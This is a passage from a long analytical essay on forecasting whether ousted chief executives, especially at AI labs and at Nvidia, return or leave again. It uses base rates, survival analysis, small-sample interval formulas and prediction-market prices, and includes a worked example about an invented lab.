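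Companies led by returning chief executives had annual stock returns 10.1 per cent lower than companies led by first-time chief executives. The gap remained when the researchers compared returning chief executives only with others hired in a crisis. Howell, one of the researchers, writes that returning founders did especially badly, as did those who returned in fast-changing industries, where their experience had gone out of date.

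Founders were also much more likely to return. They made up 4 per cent of all the chief executives but 44 per cent of those who returned.

A newer count covers the larger Russell 3000. *Why boomerang CEOs aren’t the worst option, according to new data* (MacLellan, 2023) reports figures from Insightia, a corporate governance data company. Insightia counted 19 returns in 2022 and 13 in the four years from 2018 to 2021, or about three a year, so 2022 may have been unusual. The five-year average was again between six and seven returns a year, but among twice as many companies.

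Most of these people were probably not reinstated in the sense used here. They had been away for two years and four months on average, and boards usually brought them back because a successor had failed or nobody else was ready. In two typical cases from *The boomerang era* (MacLellan, 2025), the board did not have to admit that removing the chief executive had been a mistake. Rob Katz had led the ski company Vail for 16 years before stepping down in 2021, and the board asked him back in 2025 after a strike and a loss of market share under his successor. At the insurer UnitedHealth, Stephen Hemsley was already chairman when he returned as chief executive.

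Neither the study nor Insightia's count separates people who had been forced out from those who had left willingly, so we can calculate only a rough upper limit. If total departures stayed near their average, exechange's yearly shares imply about 450 forced exits from 2018 to 2022. Insightia counted 32 returns in those years. Even if every returner had been forced out, only about 7 per cent of ousted leaders would have come back. The true figure is probably much lower, and lower still for returns within 24 months.

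These counts could miss very quick reversals. When Gentry and colleagues cleaned their data, they discarded 2,434 apparent changes of leadership, including cases in which the chief executive was still in office. They might have mistaken a leader who left and returned within a fortnight for one of those errors and discarded that case too. But it would take many such cases to change the general picture, and reversals at large listed companies usually make the news.

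Insightia also found that returners stayed about 18 months the second time, compared with an average of seven years for chief executives in the index. This is a weak guide to Huang's prospects, because boards often bring back a former leader as a caretaker while they look for somebody new, whereas Nvidia's board stopped searching when it took him back. The 18-month average is also bound to be too low, because the data started in 2018 and a long second stint could not have finished by 2023, when 22 companies still had a returned leader.

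### Interim leaders, activist campaigns and boardroom quarrels

Large samples are much less useful for predicting how long a dispute will last, because researchers record when and why a chief executive left, but seldom when the dispute began or ended.

Gentry and colleagues note that interim and other short-lived chief executives often serve less than a year, but most datasets treat them as noise. exechange leaves out interim leaders' departures, and *Data on departure reasons in US CEO turnover over fiscal years 1992-2020* drops cases in which an interim served for less than two years.

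Better data on interim chief executives would help only a little, because their time in the job mostly depends on how long it takes to find a successor. Stability AI's interim leaders served for about three months after Emad Mostaque's future was settled. Colette Kress served for 11 days at Nvidia because the board abandoned its search. An interim leader still in place after several months is therefore more likely to be a sign of a slow search than of a continuing dispute.

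Activist investors such as Elliott and Third Point rarely ask for a new leader. Only 3 per cent of activist campaigns worldwide in the first half of 2026 demanded a change of management, according to Barclays figures cited by O'Kelley and Combe. The average length of all campaigns would therefore mostly reflect disputes over mergers and sales. A campaign that ends with the chief executive leaving may also have started over something else, as Third Point's did at Yahoo.

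Disputes between directors are better documented at listed companies. Under SEC rules, a company must report a chief executive's exit within four business days, but it doesn't have to give a reason. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must briefly describe the disagreement. The rules don't set out how specific that description has to be, as exechange points out.

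These filings help identify disputes, but they do not measure how long disputes last. Directors may have argued for months before one resigned, and those who stayed may keep arguing without having to report it. The small sets of AI and technology cases over-represent memorable disputes, but they are still better evidence of duration than the large samples.

### Which figures carry over to AI labs

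AI labs have forced out their chief executives at about the same rate as ordinary companies. The two removals in the lab-years counted earlier, at OpenAI and Stability AI, come to 2.8 per cent a year, or 4.8 per cent if Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit are left out. Both figures fall within the range of 2 to 5 per cent for ordinary companies. But with only two removals, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 2.8 per cent figure runs from 0.3 to 10.2 per cent, so the true rate at AI labs could be well below or well above that of ordinary companies.

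The total departure rate of 10 per cent is a less suitable base rate for Altman because much of it comes from retirement, and he is in his early forties, about 20 years below the average retirement age. A forecast of whether he will leave "for any reason" should start from the forced-exit rate and add something for a voluntary change of job.

Control matters more than age in determining whether a chief executive is forced out. Ewens and Malenko found that founders usually control a start-up's board at first, that independent directors later hold the deciding vote, and that investors then take control. The leading AI labs have unusual control arrangements and have mostly not followed this path. The studies of founder replacement therefore apply much better to a company like Stability AI, where an outside investor pressed for a change, than to the largest labs. Musk can block his own removal,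 so even the ordinary hazard of 0.8 per cent a quarter greatly overstates his risk.

Departures at young or private labs are also harder to track. *Data on departure reasons in US CEO turnover over fiscal years 1992-2020* includes only companies with at least six consecutive years of data, which would exclude Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence even if they were listed. Private labs have no public share price for exechange to use in its scoring and no duty to report resignations to the SEC, so quiet removals are easier to miss.

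The research on returning chief executives fits the AI industry worst. Of the three AI-industry chief executives known to have been forced out, Altman, Mostaque and Huang, two came back within a fortnight. If each had a 7 per cent chance of returning, the upper limit for listed companies, the probability of at least two returns would be about 1.4 per cent. But Nvidia is not a lab, and it is on the list largely because its dispute was dramatic. Among the labs alone, one of two leaders returned. At the same rate, the probability of at least one return would be about 14 per cent, so this result is not especially surprising.

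Still, 7 per cent is probably too low for a founder whose staff, investors or government want him back, because it describes ousted chief executives in general, most of whom have no such support. It is a sensible starting estimate on the day a lab announces a dismissal, but it should rise quickly if a campaign for his return begins.

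## Calculating the probabilities from the cases

Data from listed companies suggest that at most about 7 per cent of ousted chief executives come back, but one of the two leaders forced out of AI labs did. A forecaster has to combine these very different rates into one probability and then revise it as news arrives, both of which can be done in a spreadsheet.

### Choosing and weighting the cases

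It helps to use both a narrow reference class of close matches and a broad one that includes looser matches. For the length of a public dispute, the narrow class is the three AI disputes that stayed undecided for more than a day: Altman's removal, Musk's bid for OpenAI, and Huang's removal. The broad class adds seven disputes from elsewhere: Intel, Micron, Yahoo, the University of Virginia, Market Basket, Benchmark's lawsuit at Uber, and Arm China.

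One formula combines the two classes:

estimate = (k + m × b) ÷ (n + m)

Here n is the number of narrow cases, k is how many of them had the outcome, and b is the rate of the outcome among the other cases. The weight m is how many narrow cases all the other cases together count as. The rate b excludes the narrow cases so that they aren't counted twice.

The data don't determine m, so we have to choose it by judging how closely the outside cases resemble the one at hand. If we count each outside dispute as half an AI dispute, m is 3.5 for the seven outside disputes. All three AI disputes and four of the seven outside disputes ended within 30 days. The estimated probability that a new dispute will do so is therefore (3 + 3.5 × 4/7) ÷ 6.5, or 77 per cent. Halving m raises the estimate to 84 per cent, and doubling m lowers it to 70 per cent.

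The three AI disputes alone would give a probability of 100 per cent, but three cases are too few to justify that figure. The disputes outside AI are useful mainly because some of them took a long time to settle.

### How long the dispute will last

The standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use to measure how long patients survive. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain it as a chain of conditional probabilities. To be undecided after day 10, a dispute has to get past day 4, then past day 8, then past day 10. If S(t) is the probability that a dispute is still undecided after day t, then

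S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one bracket for each day up to t on which any dispute ended. In each bracket, d is the number that ended that day and n is the number still open just before.

| Day | Disputes that ended | S(t), all ten equal | S(t), AI disputes counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Altman's removal, Musk's bid, Intel | 70% | 62% |
| 8 | Micron | 60% | 54% |
| 10 | Yahoo | 50% | 46% |
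| 11 | Nvidia | 40% | 31% |
| 16 | University of Virginia | 30% | 23% |
| 65 | Market Basket | 20% | 15% |
| 94 | Uber, Benchmark's lawsuit | 10% | 8% |
| 687 | Arm China | 0% | 0% |

Counting the AI disputes double gives each outside dispute half the weight of an AI dispute. Three of the outside disputes are on the list only because the leader came back. Leaving them out would raise the share of disputes that ended within 30 days from 70 to 71 per cent.

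All ten disputes have ended, so S(t) is the share that lasted longer than t. The formula is more useful for full settlement, where some cases are censored. Intel settles on day 4, which leaves 9/10 unsettled. Micron then drops out because nothing is known about its aftermath, so eight disputes remain when Yahoo settles on day 13, and the unsettled share falls to 9/10 × 7/8, or 79 per cent. Nvidia drops out on day 22. OpenAI settles on day 112, with six disputes remaining, and Uber on day 168, with five, which lowers the unsettled share to 53 per cent. Market Basket settles on day 172, when its share sale closes, which lowers the figure to 39 per cent.

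The median time to full settlement is therefore 172 days, the first day on which fewer than half of the disputes remain open. Counting only the six disputes known to have finished would lower the median to 140 days, because it would leave out Musk's bid and Arm China, both open for more than 600 days.

This works only if a case drops out for reasons unrelated to how long it will last, which Clark and colleagues call uninformative censoring. Nvidia meets this condition because it drops out only because the count stops on 4 December. The condition would not hold for a dispute that reporters stopped covering because it had calmed down.

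Forecasters usually join a dispute partway through, and need the chance that it will end in the next s days given that it has already lasted t:

P(settled by t + s, given unsettled at t) = 1 − S(t + s) ÷ S(t)

For a dispute still undecided on day 5, for example, S(5) is 70 per cent and S(12) is 40 per cent, so the chance of a decision within another week is 1 − 40/70, or 43 per cent. In the figures in brackets, each AI dispute counts twice.

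| Still undecided on | Decided within 7 more days | Within 30 more days | Within 90 more days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 30% (38%) | 70% (77%) | 80% (85%) |
| Day 5 | 43% (50%) | 57% (63%) | 86% (88%) |
| Day 14 | 25% (25%) | 25% (25%) | 75% (75%) |

The chance of a decision within a week rises at first because none of the ten disputes ended before day 4. The chance of a decision within 30 days falls from 70 per cent on day 0 to 25 per cent on day 14. The three AI disputes alone give no estimate for day 14, because all of them had ended by then and the formula would divide zero by zero.

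These percentages are rough. Seven of ten disputes ended within 30 days, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 39 to 91 per cent (the method is explained below). The day-14 row depends on only four disputes.

A dispute that has lasted longer usually has longer to run, because disputes differ in difficulty and the easy ones end first. The disputes still running at day 14 are mostly cases like Market Basket, where somebody had to raise $1.6 billion, or Arm China, where the board could not enforce its decision. In their first 14 days, the ten disputes ran for a combined 97 days and six ended, a hazard of about 6 per cent a day. The other four ran for a combined 806 days more, a hazard of 0.5 per cent a day. Arm China accounts for most of those days, but even without it the later hazard is only 2.3 per cent a day. Clark and colleagues describe a similar fall in risk among patients recovering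 from surgery.

A firm deadline can reverse this pattern. Virginia's governor gave the university's board until 26 June to decide, and it voted that day. If a shareholder vote or a financing deal will force a decision, its date is a better guide than the curve to when the dispute will settle.

Testing the method on a past dispute requires removing that dispute from the table first. On day 5 of the Nvidia dispute, the board's chair told investors that the board had no intention of bringing Huang back, according to TheWrap's *Jensen Huang Returns as Nvidia CEO After Scandal-Plagued Exit*. Six of the other nine disputes lasted beyond day 5, and two of those six ended within the next week. A forecaster using those six would have put the chance of a decision by day 12 at 33 per cent, perhaps lower after such a firm statement, but the decision came on day 11.

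### Estimating a rate from a handful of cases

No leader in the main set of reinstatements left again within a year, out of four who had been back that long. The raw rate is zero, but nobody should forecast zero. A common remedy is to add half a case with the outcome and half a case without it:

estimate = (k + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1)

For 0 of 4 this gives 10 per cent. The formula is the average of a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each rate is after k outcomes in n cases. The 95 per cent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent of that curve. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, k+0.5, n−k+0.5) gives the lower limit, and changing 0.025 to 0.975 gives the upper one. If k is zero, the lower limit is zero.

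*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends this interval, or a very similar one by Edwin Wilson, for samples of 40 or fewer. It shows that the usual textbook interval is unreliable. With 40 cases and a true rate of 50 per cent, the textbook 95 per cent interval contains the true rate only 91.9 per cent of the time. For 0 of 4 cases, it would run from zero to zero.

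| Outcome for a reinstated leader | Cases | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed strain within 180 days | 2 of 4 | 50% | 12–88% |
| Second exit within a year, main cases | 0 of 4 | 10% | 0–44% |
| Second exit within a year, with the four less certain cases | 1 of 8 | 17% | 1–45% |
| Second exit within five years, with the less certain cases | 3 of 7 | 44% | 14–77% |

The less certain cases are Wu Changjiang, Sean Rad, Micree Zhan and Rahul Yadav. Even the 44 per cent limit in the second row may be too low. Brown and colleagues found that the interval is too narrow when the outcome has never happened. They suggest an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 60 per cent for four cases.

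Counting leaders this way ignores Huang, who has not been back for a year, and it gives a separate answer for each period. A hazard avoids both problems. Add up the time that every reinstated leader has been back, including those still in the job, and divide the number of second exits by it. With so few exits, add half of one here too:

hazard = (exits + 0.5) ÷ total time observed

P(exit within s) = 1 − e^(−hazard × s)

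The four leaders who completed a first year and Huang's 11 days give a total of 4.03 leader-years without an exit. Adding half an exit gives a hazard of 0.5 ÷ 4.03, or 12 per cent a year, which means a 3 per cent chance of an exit over 90 days and 12 per cent over a year. Since nobody left, the estimate is above zero only because of the added half.

Using all the years since each return gives a much lower figure. Appleton lasted 16 years, Sullivan 6, Demoulas 11 and Altman 3 so far. That is about 36 leader-years with one exit, or 4 per cent a year after adding half an exit to the count. But most of those years came long after the original dispute. If the risk fades as a leader settles back in, the first-year figure is the better guide to the first year. The less certain cases support this, since three of the four leaders in them left the post again within 19 months.

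### Adding the cases nobody remembers

The case lists over-represent dramatic disputes relative to quiet ones. One way to check how much this affects the probabilities is to add hypothetical quiet disputes and recalculate.

If ten other AI start-ups had forced out their leaders without much publicity and none of those leaders had returned, the return rate at labs would drop from 1 of 2 to 1 of 12, and the estimate from 50 to 12 per cent. Weighting the two labs against listed companies makes much the same correction, because the listed companies include the kind of little-publicised cases without a return that are missing from the lab sample, so doing both would correct for the same bias twice.

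Missing short disputes would have a limited effect on the forecasts. Suppose the list left out five disputes, which ended after 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 days. With AI disputes counted double, adding them would raise the chance that a new dispute ends within a week from 38 to 50 per cent, and within 30 days from 77 to 83 per cent. The day-14 forecasts would not change, because they use only disputes that were still going at day 14.

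The estimate for second exits is probably biased the other way, because leaders who lost the job twice are easier to find than those who came back and stayed. The nine reinstated leaders, including the less certain cases, have one exit in 7.2 first-year leader-years, a hazard of 21 per cent. If the search missed eight leaders who each lasted the year, adding them would cut the hazard to 10 per cent. The number missed is unknown, but the first-year figure of 12 per cent from the main cases falls between these two, which is a reason to use it.

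Hidden starting dates cause a different error, which Clark and colleagues call left censoring. Counting from the first public act avoids it, but even that date is sometimes debatable. Starting Nvidia's dispute at Huang's admission on 8 November makes it 15 days long instead of 11. With AI disputes counted double, the estimated chance that a new dispute ends within 14 days then falls from 69 to 54 per cent.

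### Forecasting a dismissal at an AI lab

Larkfield is an invented frontier lab. On Monday its board dismisses the founder and chief executive, who has no controlling vote, and appoints an interim replacement. On Wednesday most of the staff threaten to quit unless she returns. What is the chance that she is back within 30 days of her dismissal?

On Monday the narrow class is the two leaders forced out of labs, Altman, who returned, and Emad Mostaque, who did not. The broad class is chief executives who left listed companies, with a return rate of 7 per cent. That rate covers hundreds of exits, but few involved a founder whom staff and investors thought irreplaceable, so it counts as perhaps ten lab cases. Combining the two classes gives (1 + 10 × 0.07) ÷ 12, or 14 per cent. The 7 per cent is an upper limit for ousted chief executives in general, but founders return more often than others,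 so these two errors partly cancel out.

How far the staff letter should raise this estimate depends on how much more common such threats are among leaders who return than among those who don't. This comparison excludes Altman and Mostaque because their cases already influenced the 14 per cent. Of the other four returners in the main set, only Demoulas had staff walking out or threatening to in large numbers. Huang had a petition, but Noroeste's *Nvidia restituye a Huang como presidente y CEO tras voto unánime* (2026) reports that its signatories included the chief executive of Shopify, an outsider who couldn't threaten to leave Nvidia. None of four leaders who failed to return (Scott Thompson, Travis Kalanick, Adam Neumann and Allen Wu) is known to have had a comparable staff threat. With the half-case formula, 1 of 4 becomes 30 per cent and 0 of 4 becomes 10 per cent, so the threat is about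 three times as common among returners.

Choosing cases by their outcome invalidates a base rate, but it distorts this comparison less, which uses only how common threats were within each group. The comparison still depends on the cases in each group being typical. Cases with revolts are easier to remember and may be overrepresented, so the true ratio is uncertain.

Applying the ratio means converting the probability to odds, multiplying by the ratio, and converting back. A chance of 14 per cent is odds of 0.165 to 1. Three times that is 0.495 to 1, or 33 per cent. Four of the five returns in the main set came within 30 days, so the half-case formula gives a 75 per cent chance that a return happens within that time. The founder's chance of being back within 30 days is therefore 0.33 × 0.75, or 25 per cent.

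On Thursday, Larkfield's largest investor also calls for her return, saying it fears losing the staff. The investor is reacting to the letter, so most of this evidence is already in the estimate. Tripling the odds again, which would raise her chance of ever returning from 33 to 60 per cent, would count most of it twice. The estimate should rise further only if the investor does something the letter's signatories could not, such as withholding money that Larkfield needs.

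The estimate needs no adjustment for her lack of voting control, since Altman and Huang also lacked it when they returned. If she did control the votes, she could replace the directors, and these cases would be the wrong ones to use. An outside inquiry into her conduct would not lower the estimate much by itself, since both men returned before inquiries had finished.

The starting class moves the answer a long way. The table keeps the staff letter's ratio at three throughout.

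| Starting class | Return, on Monday | Return, after the staff letter | Back within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies only | 7% | 18% | 14% |
| Listed companies and two labs | 14% | 33% | 25% |
| Listed companies, two labs and Nvidia | 21% | 44% | 33% |
| Two labs only | 50% | 75% | 56% |

The second row is the best supported. The first leaves out the AI industry, and the last is based on two people. Including Nvidia is defensible but probably makes the estimate too high.

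How long the dispute will last is a separate question, because the board could also end it by outlasting her. As of Wednesday, the chance of a decision by day 14 is 76 per cent if AI disputes are counted double and the five forgotten short disputes are added. Without those five, it is 69 per cent.

### Forecasting a second exit two weeks after a return

Huang will have been back for two weeks on 7 December 2026. If we know nothing else about a reinstated leader at that point, the main cases imply a 3 per cent chance of a second exit in the next 90 days and a 12 per cent chance in the next year. An ordinary chief executive's chance of a forced exit is about 0.8 per cent a quarter.

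Most of the facts that look alarming about Huang were also true of other reinstated leaders, so they don't justify raising these figures. He lacks a controlling vote, but the others did not control their boards alone either. Sullivan also had to work under the person who had removed her. Huang has some protection because employees "had overwhelmingly supported his return," according to Mint, but strong staff support is common among leaders who come back.

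The Nvidia board's investigation is unfinished, and an adverse report could give the directors a new reason to force Huang out. It is better to treat this as a separate way Huang could leave than to multiply the hazard by a guess. That means estimating the chance that the investigation finishes in time and, if it does, the chance that its findings force him out.

By 7 March the investigation will have run for 119 days, compared with 91 for WilmerHale's review of Altman's firing. But Nvidia is also re-examining some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan, according to CBS News, and this could slow the investigation. A 70 per cent chance that the report is finished within 90 days seems reasonable, rising to 95 per cent within a year.

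The chance that the findings end Huang's tenure is much harder to estimate. After an outside or internal investigation, the boards of Arm China and Market Basket dismissed their leaders and OpenAI's kept Altman. Two dismissals in 3 cases give 63 per cent with the half-case formula. However, Market Basket's directors had suspended Demoulas before they commissioned their investigation, while OpenAI's board, like Nvidia's, had already taken its leader back. OpenAI's case alone, with no dismissal, gives 25 per cent. The estimate here is slightly higher, at 30 per cent, because Huang admitted that he did not tell the board about Alice Huang.

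Experts quoted by Reuters disagreed about whether the board would act. John Busenbark, a business professor at Notre Dame, thought it would most likely dismiss Huang, while Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial saw very little chance that directors would do anything before the findings. The investor Nancy Tengler said, "If he's culpable, he will be gone." Birmingham's and Tengler's views both support treating the report of the findings as the main danger to Huang.

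The chance of an exit because of the report is 0.70 × 0.30, or 21 per cent, in the next 90 days, and 0.95 × 0.30, or 28.5 per cent, in the next year. Combining these with the 3 and 12 per cent for everything else gives:

- within 90 days: 1 − 0.79 × 0.97 = 23 per cent
- within a year: 1 − 0.715 × 0.88 = 37 per cent

Traders on the prediction market Polymarket had reached a similar figure by the end of March, just over one in four, according to More's *Nvidia stock erases most Jensen Huang return gains*.

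The late quarterly filing, the weak financial controls and Huang's 138 answers of "I do not recall" to House investigators add little to this forecast. They mostly concern the same undisclosed relationships and doubtful chip sales that the board is investigating, so they should be counted within the 30 per cent and not as a further multiplier. The congressional scrutiny was also no surprise, since House committees had arranged their interviews before the directors took Huang back.

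Nvidia's shareholders elect directors in June, outside the 90 days but within the year. Large investors angry about an adverse report could vote against directors who kept Huang. This is one way the report could lead to his removal, so the 30 per cent already includes it too.

| Reference class for exits unrelated to the report | 90 days | One year | 90 days, with the report | One year, with the report |
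|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chief executives | 1% | 3% | 22% | 31% |
| Five reinstated leaders, all years | 1% | 4% | 22% | 31% |
| Five reinstated leaders, first year only | 3% | 12% | 23% | 37% |
| Nine reinstated leaders, first year only | 5% | 19% | 25% | 42% |
| The nine plus eight forgotten quiet returns | 2% | 9% | 23% | 35% |

For a reinstated leader with no investigation pending, the chance of leaving within a year ranges from 3 to 19 per cent, depending on the choice of reference class. For Huang, that choice changes the 90-day chance by only three percentage points, because the result depends far more on how likely the report is to force him out. If that likelihood is 10 per cent instead of 30, his chance of leaving falls to 10 per cent within 90 days and 20 per cent within a year. If it is 63 per cent, his chance of leaving rises to 45 per cent within 90 days and 64 per cent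 within a year.

That 30 per cent is therefore the first number to dispute for anyone who disagrees with the forecast, and it will also go out of date fastest. If the investigation ends and the board keeps Huang, an exit by that route becomes much less likely, and the forecast drops back towards 3 per cent for the following 90 days. If the report is late, the risk is postponed and the one-year figure hardly changes.

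## What prediction markets said, and how to use them

While Altman and Huang were out of their jobs, people used prediction markets to bet on whether they would return. These markets sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 31 cents means that traders collectively put the chance of the event at about 31 per cent.

Kalshi, which US regulators oversee, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, use real money. Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus collects probability estimates without betting.

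### Huang's exit and return

On 9 November 2026, three days before Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, Polymarket's traders gave a 16 per cent chance that his exit would be public by the end of the year. The chance of an exit by the end of March was 22 per cent, and the trading volume was about $305,000, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is likely to keep his job for now*. The year-end odds jumped above 70 per cent before the announcement, when the press reported the board's plans, according to *Nvidia Aktie*. *Betting markets see a longtime Nvidia insider as the favorite* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that the volume had passed $22.5 million by midday on 12 November.

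Prediction markets consistently underestimated the chance of Huang's return to Nvidia. Polymarket opened a contract on when he would rejoin the company on the afternoon of 12 November. Two days later, it showed a 6 per cent chance by 30 November, 11 per cent by 31 December and 31 per cent by the end of 2027. *Nvidia stock teeters again* (Pringle, 2026) reported the chances on 16 November as 12 per cent by 31 December and 40 per cent by the end of 2027. It also quoted the analyst Dan Ives, who saw "no chance" of a comeback.

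Kalshi's main contract was on who would be Nvidia's next chief executive, excluding interim leaders. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s next CEO* reported that Huang's price reached 15 per cent on 13 November, then fell to about 7 per cent. By 16 November it was 17 per cent, with more than $12.4 million traded, according to International Business Times' *Rene Haas Leads Kalshi Odds to Become Next Nvidia CEO*.

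On the evening of Sunday 22 November, hours before the announcement, Polymarket's traders gave Huang an 11 per cent chance of being the next chief executive. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data-centre business, was the favourite at only 13 per cent. Huang's price rose to 19 per cent by early Monday and 97 per cent once Nvidia confirmed the news, according to *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang’s odds of returning at 11%* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Traders had bet more than $11 million on that contract, so the poor forecast was not due to a lack of money. More gives a price of 3 per cent minutes before the announcement, probably for a different contract with a nearer deadline.

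*Someone could pocket $261,000 on a Kalshi bet on Huang's Return* (Shalev, 2026) reports that 300,000 contracts on Huang changed hands within one second that Sunday afternoon, for $39,000. They paid out $300,000 the next day. Shalev suggests that the buyer had inside knowledge, but the bet could also have been a lucky guess, since the administration's shift towards Huang was partly visible by then. Kalshi's price rose only from about 11 to 17 cents between Friday evening and the announcement, so any insider buying moved it too little to warn anyone else.

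### Altman's return, day by day

Polymarket's contract on Altman would pay if he "resumes his role as CEO of OpenAI" by the end of 31 December 2023. The market was small, with a final volume of $367,000 and 225 traders, according to Struct's *sam back as ceo of openai*.

On Saturday 18 November, the day after the firing, prediction market traders favoured Mira Murati for the permanent job and thought Altman was unlikely to return within a year, according to *Yesterday OpenAI fired its CEO*. His odds seem to have improved while he was negotiating on Sunday, but they dropped to 10 per cent after Bloomberg reported Emmett Shear's appointment, according to CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023). Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) describes a Manifold chart with the same pattern, in which the price collapsed on the day of the firing, recovered,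 fell again and finally rose. The Manifold price had been steady before the firing, so traders there had no warning.

On Monday, as the staff letter spread, Polymarket's price was as low as 18 cents around midday, then climbed to about 50. It reached 55 late that evening, when Bloomberg reported intensive negotiations, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023). OpenAI announced the agreement about a day later.

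One trader bought at 11 to 12 per cent, apparently during the crisis, in a Manifold market on whether Altman would be chief executive at the end of 2024. The price later reached 93 per cent (Manifold's *Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI*). Metaculus asked whether he would return before 2026, and its 179 forecasters finished at 99 per cent (*Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI as CEO before 2026?*). Forecasters could revise their estimates after the news, so that closing figure is not evidence of foresight. The same applies to another Metaculus question, *Will Sam Altman leave OpenAI (again) before 2025?* (2024), which closed at 0.1 per cent.

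### Scoring the misses

A simple way to score a forecast is by its squared error. This is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a certain but wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

| When | What happened | Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
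| 19 November 2023, night | Altman back by year-end | 10% | 0.81 |
| 20 November 2023, midday | Altman back by year-end | 18% | 0.67 |
| 20 November 2023, late evening | Altman back by year-end | 55% | 0.20 |
| 9 November 2026 | Huang out by year-end | 16% | 0.71 |
| 14 November 2026 | Huang back by 30 November | 6% | 0.89 |
| 16 November 2026 | Huang back by year-end | 12% | 0.77 |
| 22 November 2026, evening | Huang is next chief executive | 11% | 0.79 |
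| 23 November 2026, early morning | Huang is next chief executive | 19% | 0.66 |

All the prices in the table come from Polymarket. They were poor forecasts, but forecasts based on past cases would have been little better. The 7 per cent return rate for ousted chief executives at listed companies would have given a Brier score of 0.86 on Huang's return, and the 14 per cent estimate for a newly dismissed lab founder would have given 0.74. Ives's "no chance", taken literally, scores 1, the worst possible.

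The two misses on Huang, at 16 and 11 per cent, don't show that prediction markets are badly calibrated, though Grigera Naón wrote that the Nvidia result had weakened the case for them as forecasting tools. A market is well calibrated if events priced at 11 per cent happen about 11 per cent of the time. If traders priced 100 events at 11 per cent and 11 of them happened, the market would be perfectly calibrated, even though each of those 11 would score 0.79. The other 89 would score 0.01 each, and the average would be about 0.10.

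Journalists write about the 11 surprises and seldom about the 89 leaders who kept their jobs or, once removed, did not return. Even if traders correctly put a 10 per cent chance on a surprise in each of 20 separate leadership disputes, there would be a 61 per cent chance of at least two surprises. Testing calibration properly would require the prices of every contract on a leader's exit or return, recorded at a fixed time before each deadline.

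### The odds after the Senate hearing

After Huang testified on 3 December 2026, Kalshi's traders put the chance that he would be out before March 2027 at about 33 per cent, before July at 41 per cent and before 2028 at 48 per cent, according to VietNamNet, citing CNBC. The March figure had been close to 20 per cent before the hearing, according to The Daily Jagran, also citing CNBC.

The exact deadlines matter, and "before March" probably means before 1 March. The Daily Jagran writes "by March", but Kalshi's exit contract in November had cut-offs on 1 January and 1 July, according to International Business Times' *Kalshi Traders Give Jensen Huang 33% Chance of Leaving Nvidia CEO Role*.

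Three probabilities with different deadlines are hard to compare directly, but they can be turned into monthly hazards:

hazard = ln(chance he is still in post at the start ÷ chance at the end) ÷ months

Over the 2.86 months from 4 December to 1 March, the chance that he is still in post falls from 100 to 67 per cent, so the hazard is ln(1 ÷ 0.67) ÷ 2.86, or 14 per cent a month. The last column compares each hazard with the ordinary rate of forced exits, 0.8 per cent a quarter or 0.28 per cent a month.

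| Period | Still in post, start to end | Hazard per month | Multiple of the ordinary rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 to 1 March 2027 | 100% to 67% | 14% | 50 |
| 1 March to 1 July 2027 | 67% to 59% | 3% | 11 |
| 1 July 2027 to 1 January 2028 | 59% to 52% | 2% | 7 |

If the first deadline is really 31 March, the first hazard drops to 10 per cent. The multiples are also somewhat too high, because the contracts pay out on any departure, including a voluntary one. About 0.9 per cent of chief executives leave each month for any reason. Huang's hazard is about 16 times that rate until March and a little over twice that rate by late 2027.

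Traders evidently think an exit is most likely early on. Polymarket's prices follow a similar pattern, implying about a 1 in 8 chance of an announced exit by the end of December and just over 1 in 4 by the end of March. That works out at 15 per cent a month in December and about 5 per cent a month after that. More links the timing to the new Democratic Congress, which takes over in January. The board's investigation explains it at least as well, since it may finish in the same months.

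The two markets gave different odds, though. Kalshi's traders gave 33 per cent for an exit before March, while Polymarket's gave little more than 25 per cent for a period that probably runs a month longer. Kalshi uses Bloomberg's reporting to settle its contract and Polymarket requires an official statement from Huang or Nvidia, but that difference shouldn't matter much, because a listed company has to announce its chief executive's departure. The gap more likely comes from differences in who was trading and when reporters checked the prices, and it suggests that either figure could be off by several percentage points.

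The longer forecast is even less certain. Reports published within a few days of the hearing put Polymarket's odds of an exit by the end of 2027 at about 40 per cent (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Nvidia* (2026)), 46 per cent (VietNamNet) and 51 per cent (More, whose summary also gives 40 per cent).

### When to move towards the market price

A market price is most useful when important evidence is public and arriving quickly. On the Monday of the OpenAI crisis, everyone could read the staff letter and Microsoft's offer, and Polymarket's price rose from 10 to 55 per cent in about a day. The estimate from listed companies is only 18 per cent even after adjusting for the staff letter, which gives it a squared error of 0.67, compared with 0.20 for the market. That adjustment is based on a few old cases, so it can't reflect how many people had signed or where they could go, both of which traders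 could consider. In such cases, a forecaster should move most of the way to the market price.

The market price deserves much less weight when a few people are deciding in private. Nvidia's directors negotiated over a weekend without telling even their interim chief executive, so most traders had no new information to trade on. An 11 per cent price in those conditions is little more than the traders' estimate of the base rate. A forecaster shouldn't conclude from it that a return is unlikely if there are good reasons to think otherwise, such as a president lobbying the board.

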